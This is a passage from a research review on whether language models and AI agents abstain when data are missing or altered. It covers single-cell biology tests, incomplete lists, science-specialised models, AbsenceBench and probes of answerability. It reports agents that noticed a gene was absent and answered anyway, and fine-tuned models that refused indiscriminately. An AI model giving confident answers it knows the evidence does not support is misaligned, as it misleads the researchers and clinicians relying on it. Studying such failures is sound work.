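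PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and the question is about which marker a study used, so the answer is true whatever the edited file contains. A biologist taking the same test might also have picked it. The reversed version is a harder test because the values of PAX7 and PECAM1 were swapped, so the data pointed to PAX7. Eleven of the 16 runs still gave PECAM1.

Agents can have good reason to distrust reversed data. After Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells, Sonnet 5 concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. Many scientists would suspect a labelling error too. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent didn't mention any conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

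#### Hiding the names of genes

Zhang and Li tested whether the agents' prior knowledge was interfering with their answers by replacing every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions and their files. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise genes such as PECAM1. Here are the results for the three Claude Code agents.

| Measure | Real gene names (%) | Hidden gene names (%) |
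|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Credit for original answer after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

Accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but accuracy with data barely changed. The agents could therefore analyse the files. When the data were reversed, they often answered from what they already knew if they saw real names, but nearly always followed the data if they lacked that knowledge.

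Hiding the names helped less after withdrawal, because agents could still answer by elimination. They checked the three remaining genes, found none that fitted, and chose the fourth because it was missing. This strategy makes sense in a multiple-choice exam, where one option must be right, but a scientist with an incomplete dataset can't assume that.

#### Adding an option to decline

Zhang and Li also repeated all 18 questions with an extra option for insufficient data. When the data were intact, the Claude Code agents never chose this option and their accuracy was 97%. When evidence was withdrawn, they chose it in 57% of runs, and the credit they received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case without the option, Sonnet reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing but still answered a question about which cell type expresses it, calling its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation".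 It abstained when the option was available.

These rates imply a *d*′ of about 2.9, after the usual correction for a rate of zero. The agents were therefore very good at distinguishing intact files from damaged ones, and much of their apparent failure came from having no option to decline. But they still didn't abstain in 43% of the runs with withdrawn evidence. The option to decline made little difference when the data were reversed. Declining would have been the wrong choice in those runs, and the agents did so in 6% of them.

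The study is small, so these comparisons are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the share of reversals that Opus followed runs from 39% to 80%.

Agents are also more likely to report a problem when the change leaves a visible gap. Zhang and Li ran a smaller test on four synthetic genetics problems, where the answers are numbers instead of options. When they removed all the samples from one of two groups, the Claude agents reported the problem in 78% of runs. When they shuffled genotypes among donors, which destroyed the link between genes and outcomes but left the file looking complete, the agents never reported the problem. They fitted a model and reported roughly no effect, which arguably describes the shuffled data fairly, but a reader would take it as a finding about genetics.

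### Databases and lists

When a chemist's table has no row for gallium nitride, nobody can read its band gap from the table. But the missing row may still show whether the laboratory measured gallium nitride at all. The answer is no if the table lists every material the laboratory measured, and unknown if it lists only a selection.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn this into a rule. Let *S*(*q*) be everything the question covers and *S*(*E*) everything the source claims to cover. When the source has no matching entry, "no" is justified only if the source is complete and

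*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*),

which means that its coverage includes everything the question is about. A complete list of the papers in a conference's main track can't show that no paper in any track had a certain title.

The main test has 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same entries, none of which matches, but the description of the source differs. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The same three titles are described as coming from the conference's "master index" in one example and from its "highlights digest" in the other. The correct answer is "no" for the index and "unknown" for the digest. A model gets a pair right only if it answers both examples correctly.

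The test covers three fairly small models and seven prompts. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of "unknown" cases that the model answered "no" (a false commitment), and the second is the percentage of "no" cases that it answered "unknown" (a false abstention).

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
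| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, then reason step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, and choose "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then check the first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Write down what question and source cover | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

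Without the rule, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unnecessary "unknown". Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly trade one error for the other. This fits the instruction to choose "unknown" if uncertain, at least for Qwen and Haiku. Their *d*′ was about the same or slightly lower with it than with the rule alone (1.6 instead of 1.7 for Qwen, and about 2.0 either way for Haiku). Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rule, however, raised *d*′ from 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and Gemma, and from 2.0 to 2.6 for Haiku.

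Even with reasoning, the models usually failed when only the type of source showed that a list was incomplete. When the source stated its coverage outright, all three got at least 94% of the pairs right with the rule and reasoning. When the sources were described only by type, such as "master index" and "highlights digest", the models got between 6% and 15% right. They usually answered "no" for both sources.

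Min and colleagues asked the models to write down what the question and the source covered. In wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source (45% of wrong answers for Haiku, 50% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma). In these cases the models described the question correctly but misjudged how much information the source contained.

The problem also appears with real documents. Min and colleagues used complete and partial lists of titles from the proceedings of language-processing conferences and asked about phrases that none of the titles contained. When told the rule, Haiku correctly answered "no" for 99.2% of the complete lists but "unknown" for only 3.0% of the partial ones. Qwen made the opposite mistake, answering "unknown" for every list, complete or partial.

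When a model answers from a scientific database, an unjustified "no" may be harder to spot than an invented number. A protein database might have no record of an interaction between two proteins because nobody has looked for it. If a model reports that the two do not interact, it presents a gap in the research as a negative finding.

### What recurs across these materials

Models, including many released in 2025 and 2026, gave unsupported answers about every kind of material. They usually did better when the question or prompt gave them a way to decline. Zhang and Li provide the best evidence for this, because they added that option without changing the questions or data.

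Giving a model a way to decline doesn't help if it misjudges the evidence. In tests by Min and colleagues, "unknown" was always one of the two allowed answers, but Gemma still gave an unjustified "no" in 76% of the "unknown" cases when it didn't have the rule. Models have particular trouble with gaps that are hard to notice, such as shuffled genotypes or a list whose title only implies that it is partial. They also sometimes answer when the gap is visible, as GPT-5.2 did when labels were blurred.

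The models also fail to abstain for different reasons. In the single-cell questions, agents often gave a true answer from memory or by elimination, and hiding the gene names removed much of the problem. With blurred labels, the models had little to remember and mostly guessed wrong. With incomplete lists, they read the entries correctly but drew too strong a conclusion. A fix for one problem may therefore not help with the others.

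## Do science-specialised models abstain worse than general ones?

Training a model on chemistry might help it notice that a table lacks an entry, but there are also reasons to expect the extra training to weaken abstention. On SciCUEval, the four science-specialised models abstained slightly more often than general models of similar size when the fact was missing, although they found far fewer facts. This is weak evidence that specialisation helps, and experiments on fine-tuning suggest that it makes abstention worse.

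### How a general model becomes a chemistry model

Developers usually make a science-specialised model by training a general one further in two stages. The original chemistry model in Zhao et al.'s *ChemDFM* started from LLaMA-13B. It first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 34 billion tokens of text from chemistry papers and textbooks, then learned from 2.7 million instructions to produce reference replies to questions and requests. The 8-billion-parameter version that SciCUEval tested applies the same procedure to LLaMA-3-8B, according to the model's web page, OpenDFM's *ChemDFM* (2024).

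The second stage could weaken abstention if nearly all its questions have answers. Fine-tuning lowers the loss −log P(reference reply). If a model has a probability *r* of refusing a question, the reference answer can have a probability of at most 1 − *r*, so

loss ≥ −log(1 − *r*).

A 20% chance of refusing adds at least 0.22 to the loss on each such question, while a 1% chance adds only 0.01. Training therefore lowers *r*, the chance of refusing, and nothing raises it again unless some examples have a refusal as the correct reply. This argument covers only questions like those in the training data. When a row is missing, the model's behaviour depends on how far the habit of answering generalises beyond those questions.

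*When Confidence Fails* (2026) offers a similar explanation for general models, which seldom chose an "insufficient information" option when clinical details were missing. Even a few worked examples in the prompt may reduce abstention. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), adding examples cut Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 22.2% to 1.3% on medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. But the model's accuracy also rose by 25 points, so many of the lost abstentions may have become correct answers.

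New facts in the training data are another possible cause. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples more slowly, but once it had learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises another 2024 study, which suggests that a fine-tuned model may answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies it learned for unfamiliar training examples. If those replies were all confident, its answers would be too. Teaching a model chemistry means giving it many new facts, so the risk is relevant here, but Gekhman and colleagues tested questions without documents.

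Extra training can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models and medical models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format. Ignoring instructions would reduce abstention if the prompt told the model to abstain when unsure. But it might increase abstention with SciCUEval's printed text prompt, which asks for option labels only, because a model that ignores that instruction could refuse to answer.

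### The four specialised models on SciCUEval

The specialised models have 6 to 8 billion parameters, so the fairest comparison is with the five general models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that do not write out their reasoning.

| Model | Type | Identification accuracy (%) | Published rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Chemistry | 45.49 | 19.31 |
| SciGLM-6B | Science | 33.24 | 9.01 |
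| LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 31.96 | 6.83 |
| ChemLLM-7B | Chemistry | 20.29 | 4.09 |
| **Mean, specialised** | | **32.7** | **9.8** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 69.92 | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 75.34 | 5.88 |
| Ministral-8B | General | 56.80 | 4.76 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 71.48 | 2.53 |
| Gemma2-9B | General | 66.97 | 2.38 |
| **Mean, general** | | **68.1** | **4.9** |

The specialised models found fewer than half as many facts as the general ones but had twice the average rejection rate.

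Two of the published rejection rates appear to be wrong. ChemDFM's 19.31% is the average over six table and text sub-datasets and leaves out the four knowledge graphs. Its average over all ten, the method used for most of the other models, is 30.8%. That would put it third of the 18 models, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, and leave 14 models below 20% instead of 15. Ministral's figure leaves out the two text sub-datasets, and including them raises it to 7.6%. With both corrections, the specialised models average 12.7% and the general ones 5.5%.

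Almost all of this difference comes from ChemDFM. The other three specialised models average 6.6%, about the same as the general models. SciGLM's rate also depends heavily on the text questions. It abstained on 29% of those about materials science and 34% of those about biology, but on about 3% of the rest. Most models showed the reverse pattern, possibly because the label-only instruction suppressed their refusals, and SciGLM may have ignored that instruction.

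### Trouble with the task itself

The low identification scores make the rejection rates hard to interpret. A model that can't use a table can't reliably tell whether a row is missing, and a garbled reply to an absence question counts as a failure to abstain. Asked for all pairs of entities with a "Gene-Gene" relationship, SciGLM replied with the word "Gene" twice. Yu and colleagues say it only repeated words from the question and didn't follow the required format.

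Some specialised models did worse with the scientific material than without it. ChemLLM's overall score fell on all ten sub-datasets when it received the material, including a drop from 17.52% to 3.42% on the table of crystals. ChemDFM's score fell on four sub-datasets, including a drop from 50.88% to 26.11% on biology text. Of the five general models listed, only Gemma2 did worse with the material, and only on the two text sub-datasets.

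Grading may partly explain the specialised models' poor results. Warner and colleagues found in early trials that their grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so they rewrote it to accept an option's letter, its full text or both. Yu and colleagues don't describe how they graded such answers. If they required a strict match, the specialised models may have found more facts than they got credit for.

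ChemDFM did abstain selectively on at least two of the ten sub-datasets, though. On the protein-interaction graph, it abstained on 72.46% of the absence questions and answered 50.85% of the identification questions correctly. Even if all its identification errors were refusals, its *d*′ was at least 0.6 on that graph and at least 0.4 on the Gene Ontology graph. On the other eight, the lower bound is about zero or below, so ChemDFM's high abstention rate there could come from indiscriminate refusal.

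### ChemDFM and its nearest relative

Comparing a specialised model with its own base would remove most other differences between models. SciCUEval has no such pair. The closest is ChemDFM, which is built on Llama 3 8B, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The rates below are averages over the sub-datasets of each kind.

| Material | ChemDFM, facts found (%) | Llama 3.1, facts found (%) | ChemDFM, abstained when absent (%) | Llama 3.1, abstained when absent (%) |
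|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 39.3 | 62.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Graphs | 55.9 | 76.5 | 47.9 | 11.2 |
| Text | 37.0 | 98.2 | 11.3 | 0.3 |

ChemDFM abstained several times as often as Llama on every kind of material. This counts against the idea that chemistry training always makes a model answer more, but it doesn't show that the training made ChemDFM better at detecting when a fact is missing. ChemDFM also made many more identification errors, and an unknown share of them were refusals. Chemistry training isn't the only difference between the two models. Meta gave Llama 3.1 its own instruction training, and Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens of input, compared with about 8,000 for Llama 3. If ChemDFM kept Llama 3's limit, five full papers would often be too long for it, which would explain much of its poor score on text.

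A better pair to compare is now available: ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, which OpenDFM released in October 2025, and Qwen2.5-14B, the model OpenDFM built it on. Testing both on questions with the answer present in the material and then with it removed would take little work, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Medical models and MetaMedQA

Medical researchers have studied abstention more closely. MetaMedQA, which Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions and adds options for "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". In some questions, all the substantive options are wrong. Others are about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. Griot and colleagues tested general and medical models and found, according to *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026),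 that models that do well on standard medical questions can still fail to recognise missing answers, unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge.

Neither kind of question tests whether a model notices that a fact is missing from a document. *Could you be wrong* (2025) also disputes what a wrong answer about the Glianorex shows. ChatGPT chose an option, but when the author asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that the organ was fictional and explained the implications. The model could evidently recognise the problem, and its first answer may have been a reasonable analogy with real organs. But a doctor who received only that answer would not have been warned that the organ was fictional.

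*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses MetaMedQA with two newer OpenAI models and argues that recognising a missing option, recognising an unknowable question and being less confident when wrong are separate abilities. If so, medical training could improve one and damage another, and a single score would hide the difference.

Warner and colleagues compared several medical models with the general models they were built on. They used a win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across 19 benchmarks, including MetaMedQA. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its base, Gemma 3 27B. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 0.378, up from its base's 0.321. Baichuan-M3 was the exception, scoring 0.598 to its base's 0.603. Recent medical training has usually improved performance on medical tests, then, whereas SciCUEval's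 four older science models did poorly. But a win rate over 19 benchmarks is almost no evidence of how well a model abstains. Each pair's scores on only the MetaMedQA questions where declining was correct would be much more informative, if reported with false abstention rates.

### Abstention before and after fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, in which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on question-and-answer datasets and measured how readily it refused questions it couldn't answer, such as those with false premises or about invented concepts. Its readiness to refuse fell substantially during fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but largely recovered after only 60 steps of training on examples that included admissions of ignorance.

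They also fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tried several ways to restore its abstention. The next table gives averages over five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Treatment of the medical model | F1 for refusals (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 34.6 |
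| "I don't know" examples mixed into the medical training | 64.2 | 8.1 |
| "I don't know" examples added afterwards | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| Selected parameters restored | 73.0 | 46.2 |

Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data, the obvious remedy when every training question has an answer, raised F1 here but nearly eliminated the gap. On the questions with false premises, F1 was 67.3% and the gap was less than 4 points. A model that refused nearly everything would get about the same results if half the questions were unanswerable. The result may depend on the number and kind of examples, but it shows that adding refusals to the training data can make a model refuse indiscriminately instead of better judging which questions it can answer.

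In the last treatment, Shi and colleagues looked for parameters that mattered for refusing but little for the medical questions. They returned the ones that fine-tuning had changed most to their earlier values, then made small adjustments so that these worked with the rest. This took 256 examples and under four minutes, and left medical accuracy almost unchanged. Undoing part of the fine-tuning widened the gap, which suggests that the medical training had narrowed it. But the adjustments also used examples of refusal, so the repair could have added some ability that the original model lacked.

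The fine-tuned model answered only 10.3% of the medical questions correctly, so it was hardly a medical specialist. Real medical and chemistry models also get much longer and more varied training. Because the questions came without documents, the experiment can't show how a fine-tuned model would respond to a table with a deleted row.

Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. The classifiers still worked well after fine-tuning, even when they had been trained on the original model. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge largely intact but damages its ability to express them. If this also holds for missing table rows, a specialised model that answers anyway may still have a usable internal signal that the fact is absent.

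## Do models fail to notice the gap, or notice it and answer anyway?

A model that gives a number of sites for mp-768851, the crystal whose row is missing, may have mistaken another row for the missing one, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway. SciCUEval counts both as the same failure, but the first calls for a better way to search and the second for an incentive to report the gap.

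If models don't notice the gap, permission to abstain may make them abstain more often, but it shouldn't make them better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Their written reasoning shouldn't mention the gap, and their internal activity should be the same whether or not the material contains the fact. If they notice the gap and answer anyway, permission should make them much better at choosing, and signs of the gap should appear in their reasoning or internal activity.

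### Finding what someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice missing text, separately from whether they refuse to answer. A model receives an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. The model is told that lines may be missing, so a tendency to answer rather than refuse can't explain a low score.

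The benchmark has 4,302 pairs of documents. They are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A pair averages only about 5,000 tokens. The score is F1, which here combines the share of deleted lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that had been deleted.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Number sequences | Poems |
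|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |

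A short program that compares the two documents line by line would solve the benchmark. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per question. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were rewriting the original document to find the gaps.

A follow-up varied the share of deleted lines from almost none to half. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing and when poems were longer. Both results suggest that models will struggle with SciCUEval's tables, which lack one row out of a few hundred.

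The models were much better at finding added lines than deleted ones, but the comparison isn't fair. Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter and said so in the prompt, so a model could find one in a nineteenth-century poem without looking at the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 99 for added lines in poems and between 86 and 97 for added lines in code. Their scores for deleted lines were 57 points lower on average.

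*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed that clue in a test of newer models on legal contracts, code changes and school mathematics problems. The inserted lines matched the type of document, and the prompt didn't describe them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku found almost all the lines added to code, but Tong and colleagues describe performance on deleted lines as "far from ceiling". The comparison is better but not perfect, because an added contract clause may still stand out, for instance if it names a company that appears nowhere else. There appear to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

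Tong and colleagues mainly studied the effect of stray spaces that break up words, which are common in text extracted from PDFs. Moderate damage usually made the models worse at finding deleted lines. On code, however, all three models' scores rose steadily as more words had a space inserted after their first character. The spaces broke up long unspaced names, which probably made lines easier to match. Some of the low scores on code therefore reflect trouble matching text rather than trouble noticing that something is missing.

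### Does attention have nothing to point at?

Fu and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another inside a model. At each token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that represents roughly what to look for. Every earlier token has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token *i* receives is

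weight(*i*) = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ),

where *q* is the query and *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*. The model then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. A deleted line has no key, so no query can match it.

Attention weights always add up to 1, so attention returns something even when nothing matches well. Suppose, as a simplification, that each row of a table has one key. The requested row has a match score of 10, a row with a similar ID has 6, and two others have 4. The requested row then gets 98% of the weight and the similar one 2%. If someone deletes the requested row, the similar row's share rises to 79%, although it matches no better than before. This could explain why a model reports a value from the wrong row.

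A model that uses attention can still detect that a fact is missing. The value from the similar row can include that row's ID, which later layers can compare with the requested one. A model can also learn to put its attention weight on an uninformative token when nothing matches.

To test their hypothesis, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of ten underscores helped slightly less. (GPT-4.1-mini and Maverick have identical published scores on code with each marker, which may be a copying error.)

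This result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person or any other kind of system. The marked gaps were also still harder to find than the inserted Harry Potter lines. On code, Claude scored 64.9 with markers and 97.1 on insertions.

The order of the documents may also matter. These models can use only earlier text when they process a token. An added line is in the second document, so the model can compare it with the original, but a deleted line is in the first document, which the model processes before the copy. Presenting the shortened copy first and the full original second would test this explanation, because the deleted lines would then come after the copy.

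### Searching for a named fact

AbsenceBench asks what is missing without naming anything to look for, whereas a SciCUEval question names the crystal. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, show how much this can matter. They studied models that check medical notes written by AI from recordings of consultations. The checking model, called a judge, reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. (The researchers use such a judge in their own production work.)

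The study compared 293 notes, each built to lack one fact from the transcript, with 112 complete notes. The published rates don't include *d*′, which was calculated for this report.

| Judge | Flagged notes with an omission (%) | Flagged complete notes (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the transcript supports the note | 9.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Also checks whether anything important is missing | 40.3 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
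| Both checks, scored from 0 to 10 and averaged over eight tries | 8.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Lists the transcript's facts, then looks for each in the note | 24.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Does the same within one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag far more notes, but most of the increase came from flagging complete and incomplete notes alike, which is what one would expect from a model that doesn't notice gaps. Listing the facts first made it much better at telling the two apart. When the eight simple judge designs compared a flawed note with its correct version, they ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time if the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it was an omission, where 50% is chance.

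Reasoning may account for part of the improvement. The eight simple designs ran without reasoning, and the single prompt in the last row worked only with it. A Gemini judge that did reason caught about 20% of the omissions using one of the simple designs, and raised few false alarms. Not all reviewers share this failure, though. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages missed omissions about as often as other errors.

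A question about mp-768851 names the one item to check for, so SciCUEval should be easier in this respect than AbsenceBench or a general review of a medical note. But naming the fact isn't enough. The best method in the table still missed 63% of the notes with omissions, partly because some removed facts also appeared elsewhere in the note.

### Reading answerability from inside a model

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found evidence that models notice the gap. They gave three models, now several generations old, questions with short passages that might not contain the answer. One prompt only asked for an answer, and another also hinted at what to do if the question was unanswerable.

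Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, recognised unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with an F1 of 46.3 without the hint and 92.3 with it. Always abstaining would have scored about 67. The second dataset, Natural Questions, consists of real Google searches. Slobodkin and colleagues paired each of its unanswerable questions with the most similar paragraph that had no annotated answer, using Sentence-BERT to measure similarity, much as Yu and colleagues chose SciCUEval's distractors. On this dataset, the hint raised Flan-UL2's F1 from 13.8 to 83.9.

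That second score is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the questions were unanswerable and always abstaining would have scored about 82. But the models weren't refusing everything, since their scores on answerable questions fell by only about 8% on average with the hint. Evidently they could recognize many of the unanswerable questions, but answered them anyway when they weren't given the hint.

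Slobodkin and colleagues also looked for the distinction inside the models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these at the model's last layer, at the first token of its reply, for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a question is unanswerable:

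P(unanswerable) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the weighted sum to a probability. The probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't interpret the text itself. If it works on new questions, the activations must already contain information that separates the two groups.

The probes worked on new questions, even when the models had no hint and answered anyway. A probe trained on one dataset also largely worked on the others, so it wasn't just learning the quirks of that dataset.

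Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe might also detect something that merely correlates with answerability, such as how many words the question and passage share. A stronger test is to remove the information from the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. There also seem to be no published probes for a table of 300 rows, which is much harder to check for a missing fact than a short passage.

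### What reasoning models write before they answer

Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence because researchers can read what they write before the final answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models math problems with a flaw, such as a missing quantity or an undefined operation. (This is a different team from the one behind AgentAbstain.) The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

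On the test set, the weakest model abstained on 17% of the flawed problems and the strongest on 54%. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In many others, it reasoned in circles until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem might lack information.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model gave a correct "I don't know" at one of these points. This sounds like strong evidence of noticing, but repeated questions inflate the figure. A model that replied "I don't know" at random 5% of the time would do so at least once in 20 interruptions with a probability of

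1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The researchers recognised that such replies could be random, so they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Most of the explanations were correct, but this request tests whether a model can find a flaw after being told there is one.

Their probes are more convincing. They became more accurate at separating flawed from sound problems as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. Some of this accuracy could come from doubts the model had already written down. The probes were still useful. When one indicated a flaw, the researchers inserted a warning that the problem might be unanswerable and pushed the model to finish. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on sound problems fell only from 62% to 61%.

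#### The gap between detecting and abstaining

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway. The questions covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis, and each question had necessary information removed. Before any special training, the models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions.

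Another language model read each response and judged whether the model that wrote it had detected that information was missing. A separate check determined whether the final answer was an abstention. Five people labelled 300 responses for each task, and the judge's labels matched theirs about 96% of the time.

Gu and colleagues closely examined two open models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded abstaining on incomplete questions and answering complete ones correctly. The table divides the incomplete questions into three groups, based on the published rates and the assumption that a model noticed the gap whenever it abstained. This was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

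| Model | Not detected (%) | Detected but answered (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 5.8 | 63.6 |

The paper gives two detection rates for Qwen3 after training, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in its tables. The table in this report uses 69.4%, which fits the other published figures. Using 77.8% would raise the share of cases in which the model detected the problem but answered anyway from 5.8% to 14.2%.

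Gu and colleagues emphasise the middle column, which their training method, Judge-Then-Solve, aims to shrink. Before training, both models answered more than half of the questions on which they had detected a problem. But the first column, where the models didn't detect the problem, is larger in every row. Before training, it accounted for about two-thirds of DeepSeek's failures and three-fifths of Qwen3's. Even if the models had always acted on the doubts they wrote down, they would have failed on about half of the questions.

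Detection rates could be too low, because a model may have internal signs of a gap that it never writes down, which a probe might find. They could also be too high, because reasoning models often write passing doubts about good questions. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the judge found such doubts in responses to complete questions, so we can't calculate a *d*′ for detection. The judge's instructions also said that each question lacked necessary information, which may have encouraged it to count vague remarks as detections.

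### A refusal signal that familiar names switch off

A model might also answer because recognising a name suppresses its tendency to refuse. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) and traced which ones strengthen or suppress others.

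Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude that is active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises the name in the question, other features suppress this group. This is why Claude answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

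The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write, probably because recognising his name had suppressed its refusal.

These questions came without documents, so the study doesn't show what happens when a table lacks a row. Something similar could explain why GPT-4o abstained least on SciCUEval's molecules and Gene Ontology entries, the table and graph material on which it scored best from memory. It could also have contributed to the single-cell results, where Opus reported that the gene PECAM1 was missing and still chose it.

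A familiar name is a poor explanation for mp-768851. Few models would recognise that ID, so any default refusal should have stayed active. Perhaps a table full of similar IDs suppresses the refusal as a familiar name would, or perhaps the other models have no such default. Researchers could check by tracing the same features with and without the table.

### Which explanation fits which questions

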